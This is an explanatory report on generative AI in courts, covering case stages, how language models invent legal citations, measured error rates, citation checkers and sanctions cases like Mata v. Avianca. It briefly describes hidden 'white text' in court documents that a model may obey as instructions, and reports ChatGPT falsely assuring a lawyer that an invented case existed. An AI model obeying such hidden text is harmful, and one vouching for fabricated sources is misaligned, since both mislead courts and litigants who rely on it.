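# Documented uses of generative AI in courts and what went wrong

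## How a court case proceeds and where AI enters it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. In courts, it mostly means large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawyers use these models to write filings, people without lawyers use them to argue their own cases, and judges and their staff use them for research and sometimes to write rulings. Some courts have built their own AI systems. The errors are unusually well documented because courts keep records and explain their decisions in writing. The best-known error is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist.

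How such an error gets in and who could have caught it depend on the stage of the case. A hypothetical case in a United States federal court illustrates this. A warehouse worker texts her supervisor that she needs time off for surgery. When she comes back, the company dismisses her. She believes it did so because of the leave, which a federal statute protects. The company says she missed shifts without giving proper notice.

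### From complaint to ruling

The worker, as plaintiff, opens the case by filing a complaint that sets out what happened, which law the company broke and what she wants from the court. The company, as defendant, generally has 21 days to answer, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. It can also ask the judge to dismiss the case at once, for instance because the complaint describes nothing illegal.

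AI can enter a case with this first document. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a detector of AI-generated text over a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. The share with AI text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector raised one false alarm in 800 checks on complaints from the years before chatbots. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which used a different method based on writing style, reports a share of 13.9%. That figure covers only complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases that self-represented litigants (people who conduct a case without a lawyer) filed without a standard form. The flagged complaints in that study also contained more citations than the rest, and courts dismissed them more often.

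The next stage is discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. In this case, that means the text message, the shift records and the supervisor's testimony. Lawyers have long used software to search large collections of documents at this stage. Generative AI can also be used to forge evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns about fake text, images and video. It also covers "white text", which is white lettering on a white page that a human reader cannot see but a language model can read as an instruction.

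After discovery, the company asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. It must show that no factual dispute needs a trial and that the law clearly favors its side. Both sides file briefs, which are written arguments full of citations, and the judge may rule on the briefs alone. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a ruling like this one or a settlement. Many litigants therefore argue their case only in written filings, which are what a language model produces most easily.

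If the judge does hold a hearing, lawyers can use AI during it. In November 2026 a lawyer in an Illinois employment case consulted a chatbot on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions. She wrote that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She distinguished this from using AI to search the case record faster, and she did not penalize him. The lawyer told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. Her new courtroom rule, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026), is broader than her complaint. It forbids lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI at all while presenting an argument or during trial, which, as worded, would also rule out searching the record.

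The judge then researches the law and drafts a ruling, or has someone else do so. AI can do either job. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 22.4% used AI weekly or daily and that legal research was the most common purpose. Only 112 judges responded, so the percentages are rough. Finally, the judge signs the ruling, which takes effect when the court enters it on the docket, the official record of the case.

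### Why courts cite earlier decisions

Suppose the statute requires an employee to give notice of leave but does not mention text messages. The judge looks for earlier decisions, called precedents, on whether a text message counts as notice. If the court of appeals for her region has held that it does, she must follow that decision. Decisions from other regions may persuade her but do not bind her.

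A citation identifies such a decision, usually by the names of the parties, the volume and page where it appears, the court and the year, so that anyone can look it up. Much of a brief's force comes from its citations. A lawyer who cites an invented decision is asking the judge to follow a rule that no court made. A misattributed citation is harder to spot because the decision is real but does not contain the quotation or support the point. In a full cite-check, someone looks up every source and confirms that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim.

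A lawyer has good reason to check the other side's citations, since exposing a false one damages the opponent. A self-represented worker facing a company's law firm may not have the time or the paid databases to do this.

### Inside the judge's chambers

Judges delegated much of their work long before chatbots existed. A judge's office, known as chambers, includes law clerks, who are usually lawyers early in their careers, and often has interns as well. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), clerks typically research the law, write memos that summarize each side's arguments, draft orders and opinions, and verify citations. Some judges also want clerks to recommend who should win, while others do not want them to express any view. Only the judge decides the case, but judges "vary widely" in how much of the writing they do themselves.

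Text in a ruling can also come from the lawyers. Some judges require them to write proposed findings, which list the facts proved and the legal conclusions that follow. The judges then revise these findings before adopting any. A lawyer may also submit a proposed order, which is a complete ruling for the judge to edit and sign. In the worker's case, a paragraph that the company's lawyer generated with a chatbot could therefore end up, lightly edited, in the court's ruling.

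### What an appeal can correct

If the worker loses, she can appeal. Normally three judges hear the appeal, working only from the trial court's record. They take no new evidence or testimony, and they decide more than 80% of federal appeals on the written briefs alone, according to the U.S. Courts guide to appeals. The worker must show that the trial judge made a legal error and that it affected the decision. The appeal judges defer more to the trial judge on facts, and generally overturn factual findings only if they were "clearly erroneous". Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) explains that this is because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses, while the appeal judges' main work is to correct legal errors and set precedent for later cases.

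These limits affect which AI errors an appeal can correct. An invented precedent in the trial judge's ruling is easy to prove because no one can produce the decision. But if two genuine precedents are enough to support the ruling, the invented one may not have affected the result. An invented fact can also be corrected if the worker's lawyer notices it and can show that nothing in the record supports it. If the appeal succeeds, the judges can vacate (cancel) the ruling and send the case back to the trial court.

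All of this happens only if somebody appeals. Parties who settle give up the right to appeal, and many who lose cannot afford to. An error in the appeals court's opinion has a wider effect than one in a trial ruling, because the court's decisions bind all the lower courts in its region. The Supreme Court is the only court above it and hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year, while the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000.

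### Three kinds of software

People use the word "AI" in court for at least three different things: language models, search tools and statistical scores.

A language model builds an answer by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, which it learns to do by training on enormous quantities of writing. This process does not include looking up facts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that public chatbots do not provide answers from authoritative databases, and that they produce the likeliest combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. A chatbot can therefore produce a citation that looks plausible but is false. Developers can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a collection of documents and the model then writes its answer from the results. This gives the model real material to work from, but it can still misstate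 what the documents contain.

A search tool finds documents that already exist. The type most familiar to courts is technology-assisted review, used in discovery. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the marks to pick out similar documents from a much larger set. Two measures of its quality are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the tool found, and precision, the share of its selections that were relevant. Suppose the warehouse company holds 10,000 emails, of which 200 concern the worker's leave. If the tool selects 250 emails and 180 of them are relevant, its recall is 180/200, or 90%, and its precision is 180/250, or 72%.

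No such calculation exists for a single generated brief. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules by an employee of a state appeals court, explains why. The emails form a closed set with a known total, but a brief is one particular piece of writing, and finding one part of it sound reveals little about the rest. Researchers measure how often a given model errs on a set of test questions, but a lawyer still has to check the individual draft.

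Statistical scores turn data about a person into a number, such as the estimated chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges in criminal cases see them when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

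### Five steps of delegation

A judge can use the same chatbot to translate a paragraph or to decide who wins, so the kind of software does not show how much of the judge's work it is doing. The scale here sorts uses into five steps by how much of that work the judge hands over, and the invented leave case illustrates each step.

| Step | What the software does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Locates sources or passages | A clerk asks for earlier decisions on whether a text message counts as notice of leave. |
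| Summarize | Condenses material that exists | The clerk has a model reduce 900 pages of testimony to three. |
| Draft | Writes text toward a result that a person has chosen | The judge decides to let the case go to trial, gives her reasons, and has a model write the order. |
| Recommend | Proposes a result | The judge uploads both briefs, asks which side should win, and weighs the answer. |
| Decide | Settles the result | The software rejects the company's request, and the court issues that outcome without a judge weighing the arguments. |

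*The Delegation Divide* (2026) is an index of how far AI agents could take over tasks in many occupations, with four levels from no meaningful role for AI to full delegation. It puts searches, drafts and suggestions in the same level, step-by-step assistance. The differences between them matter a good deal in court, because a judge who receives a suggested outcome has handed over more than one who receives a list of cases.

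Official rules differ on which steps a judge may hand to AI. In New York, Williams reports, an advisory committee of the state courts has concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The Quebec courts' guidelines, as summarized by the lawyer Kyla Lee, are stricter: judges may use AI to locate information in a specified set of sources and to revise or translate text they have already written, but not to draft the reasons for a decision (Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarizing as a potentially useful task but does not recommend AI for legal research, although finding is a lower step than summarizing. The steps reflect how much of the judge's role has moved to AI, and a low step can still carry a high risk of error.

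Some errors are also much harder to see than others. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, where something is missing from it. Anyone reading a draft order can look up a false citation. But if the three-page summary leaves out the supervisor's admission that he read the worker's text message, a reader can discover the omission only by going back to the 900 pages.

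The steps can also overlap in practice. If a judge asks a model to "draft a ruling" without specifying who wins, the model has to choose a winner to write one. The draft is then also a recommendation, and a busy judge who signs it with few changes has come close to delegating the decision.

### What a judge's signature shows

Once a judge signs a ruling, it is legally the judge's own. The *Law Clerk Handbook* quotes one judge as saying, "The commission from the President issues to me, not my law clerk". Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the federal courts' administrative office likewise holds judges accountable for all the work they perform with AI.

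A judge is responsible for every ruling they sign, but the signature doesn't show whether the ruling was written by the judge, drafted by a clerk, proposed by a lawyer or produced by a chatbot. Readers outside chambers have little way of knowing, because clerks owe their judge complete confidentiality about cases, and judges in England and Wales have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Even the judge may not know whether AI was used. One person interviewed by Bloomberg Government pointed out that interns who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in chambers thinking it is fine to use it there.

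Two federal judges in the United States have issued rulings with AI errors, including false quotations attributed to the plaintiffs. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that lawyers in the cases noticed the errors and alerted the judges. The signed rulings did not show where the errors came from, but the judges later traced them to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

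## How language models invent legal sources, and how often

The clerk and the intern whose AI use led to errors in two federal rulings encountered a well-studied fault, which researchers call hallucination. Language models sometimes state as fact something that is false or has no source, because of the way they generate text.

### How a model writes a case that does not exist

Suppose the dismissed warehouse worker's lawyer asks a chatbot without a search tool for a federal appeals decision holding that a text message counts as notice of leave. The model calculates how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next, given the request and what it has written so far. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

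The model learned the standard form of American citations from the many examples in its training text, but the decision the lawyer needs may have appeared there only a few times, or never. So the model writes a plausible surname, "v.", and a company of the kind that employees sue. After a volume number and "F.3d", which stands for a series of federal appeals reports, it will almost certainly write a page number, even if nothing in the training text points to the right one. It usually cites famous decisions correctly because their names and numbers appeared together so often in training. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, calls the false output confabulation because the model's design puts fluent wording ahead of accuracy.

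The best-known invented case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", may be an example of this recombination. A lawyer cited it in a brief that led a New York judge to impose a penalty in 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a real, unrelated case has a similar name, Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings.

After a model writes a false citation, it predicts the rest of its text partly from that citation. If the lawyer asks for a summary, the most likely continuation is a set of facts and a holding (the court's ruling on the legal point) that fit the case name. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with a range of models in *HalluHard* and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later ones.

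A model could instead answer that it cannot identify such a case. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarized in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), argue that models seldom do so because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance would. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. A lawyer's situation in court is much closer to the second test.

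Models decline to answer some questions. Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and research papers that were either obscure or made up, and the models were more likely to decline when the item was made up. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. If the same holds for law, the riskiest request is for a little-known decision on a narrow point, a kind of decision lawyers often need.

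### The types of false citation

The errors differ mainly in how much work it takes to find them.

| Error | Invented example from the leave case | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The brief cites an appeals decision that no court issued. | Looking up the citation |
| Mismatched case | The case name is plausible, but the volume and page lead to a different decision. | Comparing the name with what is on that page |
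| Invented quotation | The decision is real but does not contain the quoted sentence about text messages. | Searching the opinion for the words |
| Unsupported point | The decision is about phone calls, and the brief cites it for text messages. | Reading the opinion |
| Wrong outcome | The brief says that the employee won, but she lost. | Reading the result and any later appeal |

An invented or mismatched case is a fabricated citation, since no decision matches the reference as written. The other errors are misattributed citations. Classifications vary slightly; *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) bases its own on actual court filings, also counts wrong page numbers, and puts a wrong outcome under misrepresented content. In one of the paper's tests, a ChatGPT model produced "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is Malcolm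 v. National Gypsum Co., so checking only that the page exists would not have caught the error.

A correct citation can also lead to a wrong answer if the law has changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that about half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. In one case from 2014, the court refused a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age benefit because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text can cite the right section and wrongly conclude that she would win.

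### Why searching first reduces the problem without ending it

Retrieval-augmented generation adds passages found by a search to the model's input. The model is less likely to make up a case name when its input contains real ones. However, it still writes by predicting text, and errors can occur at several points.

The search may miss the right decision and return only similar ones. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites research by Joren and colleagues (2025) in which leading models often answered even when the material they were given was insufficient. The models became more confident as the researchers added material that still did not settle the question.

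Even when a model has the right decision, it can mix in what it learned in training. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes a New York opinion that mentions a violation of a traffic statute only by its section number. Asked whether the opinion supported a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, models frequently said yes, although the opinion never uses those words. The claim describes the statute correctly, and many lawyers would accept it. But the same tendency could lead a model to attribute to a court a generally true rule that the court never stated.

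The collection can also contain fake cases. When the New York judge attached the invented Varghese decision to his order as a warning, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text, with links to other fake cases. According to UNC Law Library, they removed it within days. Some models also fail to search when they can. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a search tool, and four never used it.

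Fan and colleagues measured how much web search reduces citation errors. They asked models to cite a source for every factual claim, then checked separately whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of claims whose source did not exist as described from 38.6% to 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but 29.5% of claims still lacked support, down from 83.9%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in the mode that reasons before answering, the first share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but more than half of the claims still lacked support. Some of the remaining unsupported claims are probably due to PDFs that the models could not open, which should matter less for court opinions on ordinary web pages.

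For the legal questions, the researchers counted both kinds of failure in a single share of bad claims. With search, that share fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5 and rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2. The rise means little, because GPT-5.2's rate without search varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

### Measured error rates

Some researchers report errors per question, others per claim or per citation, so a lower figure does not always mean a better model.

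Early tests found very high hallucination rates. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models about real federal court cases, with questions ranging from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions were in tension. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* reports more than 200,000 queries to each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. According to Lou and Shin, the hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models answered without looking up the cases, and all are now several generations old.

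Magesh and colleagues (2025) then tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, including some that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. Demir reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, which is not the share of citations that were fake. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a comparison in which AI tools did legal research more accurately than lawyers. But Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not take part, so the comparison provides no newer figure for them.

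Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the name did not match the volume and page. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers did not count real cases as false when they were cited for points they do not support.

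The later models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases take more work to check, but obscurity alone probably does not explain the later rise in errors, since the GPT-4o family cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate.

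The newest models do far better on at least one test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 33 models to answer, from memory, questions drawn from decided Thai cases, and checked whether each statute section they cited existed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Three versions of Google's Gemini 4 each invented between one and four of roughly 4,000. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of theirs. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. One, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53% of its citations.

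These results don't necessarily apply to American briefs. A country's statutes are a fixed set of numbered sections, while American courts have issued millions of separate opinions, most of them rarely discussed. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) suggests that models make far more errors with precedents than with statutes. When older models such as o3 and GPT-4o mentioned a precedent, it was false or misquoted 66.9% of the time, against 14.8% for statutes. The Thai figures also show only whether a cited section exists. Even with a search tool, about 40% to 65% of the sections that the commercial models cited were not among those the court had relied on, though some may still have been relevant.

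Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests fairly recent models on American legal research. Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 55.29% strict accuracy, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 49.52% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.08%. Nearly half of Claude Opus 5's answers fell short, but perhaps few of them because of a fake case, since answers can also contain other errors.

All of these tests use well-formed questions. Lou and Shin note that people without lawyers often bury important facts, leave some out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. General research on language models suggests that each of these problems makes errors more likely, so the published rates may underestimate the error rate for self-represented litigants.

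### When the right authority is missing

Most tests include a right answer, but sometimes no court has decided the question in the lawyer's favor. Demir tested what models do when none of the listed answers is right. He used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a case but with the parenthetical description of its holding removed. The model had to pick the missing holding from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

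The six language models he tested still picked one of the wrong holdings in many of those passages, from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the six are current but cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. The multiple-choice format also makes a model more likely to choose something.

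Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the passages that had no right answer. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was on the list, compared with 4% for Gemini. A score that treats these errors alike will favor a model that guesses, even though a wrong holding can end up in a brief, while an unnecessary "none" leads to an extra search for the lawyer.

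Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, found that models also rarely expressed doubt when they had no list to choose from. They described legal problems from real American opinions to 21 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and asked which cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, so the scores don't measure how often the models invented cases. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific authority. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced some of these confident errors, but it did not help them find more of the right cases.

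### Automatic citation checkers

Liu and colleagues tested whether software can catch these errors, using 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 of them from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have contributed, and planted false citations in half of these. The other 300 were statements about what a case held, written by language models in the study by Dahl and colleagues. They ran five models on the texts, first unaided and then as agents that could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps.

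As an agent, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% unaided, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, a commercial agent running the Claude Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. For both, the share of false alarms would probably be higher in an ordinary brief, because roughly a quarter of the citations in this test were false and an ordinary brief would have fewer errors to find.

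Nearly all the agents found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to catch, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. For many decisions, only paid databases show the official page numbers. Gaps in the free databases also caused false alarms. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled about two-thirds of these as fake. GPT-5 more often checked other sources before deciding, and wrongly flagged a quarter of them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) concludes that researchers should not report the share of citations missing from a database as a hallucination rate, because it depends heavily on how complete the database is.

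Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of the cited opinion, so the models did not have to search for it, and asked whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model, an early version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 97% of 3,396 claims, which the researchers had generated from recent decisions of New York's highest court. On average, the models recognized 96% of the claims that reversed an outcome. They had more trouble when a claim credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. Their most serious weakness was accepting claims that the opinion did not address. They accepted 15.4% of these, compared with 4.3% of the claims it contradicted. One sentence can be enough to show a contradiction, but a model has to check the whole opinion to confirm that support is missing.

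Checking a model's answers with a second model can reduce errors. In Demir's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages that would go to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### The odds for a 20-citation brief

A small error rate per citation adds up over a whole brief. Suppose that 3% of a model's citations are false, a rate between the lowest that Liu and colleagues measured and GPT-5.1's 6.57%, and that each citation is false or sound independently of the others. The chance that all 20 citations in a brief are sound is then 0.97²⁰, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate, that chance would be 74%.

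A check that catches nine in ten false citations would reduce the share of citations that are false and undetected to 0.3%. The chance that the brief contains at least one such citation would then be 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. If the check had GPT-5's recall of 84.4%, the chance would be about 9%.

Errors tend to cluster, contrary to the independence assumption. Suppose half of all briefs concern familiar law and have no false citations, while the other half concern obscure questions and 6% of their citations are false. The average is still 3%, but the chance of at least one false citation is zero for a brief in the first group and 71% for one in the second, or about 35% across all briefs instead of 46%. Fewer briefs are affected, but those that are contain more errors, and a lawyer with an unusual case faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

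Two checks can also miss the same false citations. If each caught nine in ten and their misses were independent, one in a hundred would get past both. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, all seven models misjudged the same eight claims. Given their individual error rates, if their mistakes were independent, all seven would misjudge the same claim less than once in ten million claims, and the test had only 3,396. Perhaps a few of the eight were like the traffic claim, where the models' answer was defensible, but the models clearly make some of the same mistakes. The least independent check is probably asking the same chatbot, in the same conversation, whether the case it just cited is real.

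## Fabricated citations in filings by lawyers and litigants

In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether the "Varghese" decision was a real case. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz later gave the court conflicting accounts of when he had asked, and the judge held this against him.

### Mata v. Avianca

Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) traces the error from the first request to the penalty. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

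Schwartz had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from relatives and the press and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and it replied with general statements of law but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. These requests all presupposed that helpful decisions existed, and ChatGPT made them up.

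Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they found did not support the points made. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but told the judge he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

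Judge P. Kevin Castel searched for the decisions himself, could not find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. LoDuca got an extra week by saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25, LoDuca filed a sworn statement, which Schwartz had written, with texts of all but one of the decisions. ChatGPT had invented six of them. "Varghese" begins as a widow's claim over a death and turns into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another invented opinion cites itself as precedent. The lawyers did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until May 25, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

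On June 22 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the brief, and after that, unreasonable work can be enough for a penalty. Castel had raised the matter himself, and a judge in New York's federal courts who does that must find bad faith. He wrote that sloppy research alone would not have met this standard. He found bad faith because Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet, and because LoDuca had sworn to things he had made no attempt to check. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they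 had come clean in March or April.

### The count since 2023

Mata was the first widely known case, but Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists earlier decisions from Brazil, Western Australia and Maine. In the Brazilian case, the electoral court fined a lawyer who had submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. It held 719 cases by mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The count was 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest figure, 2,334, on November 23.

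Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. Many of the cases did not end in a penalty. Among 50 entries that he dated between January 9 and 23, 2026, the court issued a warning in 21.

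The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that judges ignored, or that appeared in cases settled before a ruling. It also covers some countries better than others. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court records there are easier to get, so the American share of the entries doesn't show that lawyers there are more careless than elsewhere. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". His view is fair, since the total is tiny compared with the number of lawsuits, but nobody knows how many false citations courts miss.

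### Who files them

Most of the American entries in the database involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 885 such entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involved others, such as expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, gives the fullest breakdown of the lawyers. It covers 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%.

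Pfefferkorn's explanation is that lawyers in small practices are short of time and support staff. Mata's lawyers fit this description, since they had a limited research subscription and no one to check Schwartz's work except a colleague who trusted him. Large firms usually have junior lawyers who can check citations. Most of the known errors in the sample come from small practices, but these practices also file many lawsuits. Without a figure for their share of all filings, the sample can't show how much more likely a small firm is to make such an error.

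The records contain much less information about the software. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identify the tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, AI tools from Westlaw in six, and Claude in five. In Vaquill's larger and later count, only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may simply reflect how many people use it.

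### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In Mata, one lawyer relied on another who had relied on ChatGPT. The English High Court dealt with two similar cases in its June 2025 ruling in Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five decisions that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, but the man's legal team dismissed the request. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, and the court did not believe her account of where the cases came from. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had filed the results without checking them.

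The High Court found that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. It decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior, and referred the lawyers to their regulators instead. The court concluded that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI, and called on the profession's leaders to take practical measures.

The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of false citations by late October 2026. The following week, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. A guest post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), quotes the newspaper as saying it understands that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. People can now encounter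 AI text during what feels like an ordinary search, so a rule that covers only chatbots would not address this.

Products made for lawyers can also lead to errors. In United States v. Farris, which the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court decided on April 3, 2026, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library cites Farris as a real-world example of the problem researchers had measured in legal tools that search before they answer. A well-known brand may also make lawyers less likely to check the tool's output.

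Courts sometimes excuse that trust. Charlotin's database lists a January 2026 ruling in Gharavi v. Google, where a sworn statement cited a Wisconsin case that does not exist. The judge found that the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, and refused to impose sanctions.

In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a federal case in New York, a lawyer continued to file false citations after warnings, including in documents meant to answer questions about the earlier ones. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ended the case by entering a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. This is among the harshest outcomes so far, and much of the harm fell on the client, who had not written the filings. A judge has to weigh that harm against the interests of an opponent who has paid to answer one unreliable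 brief after another.

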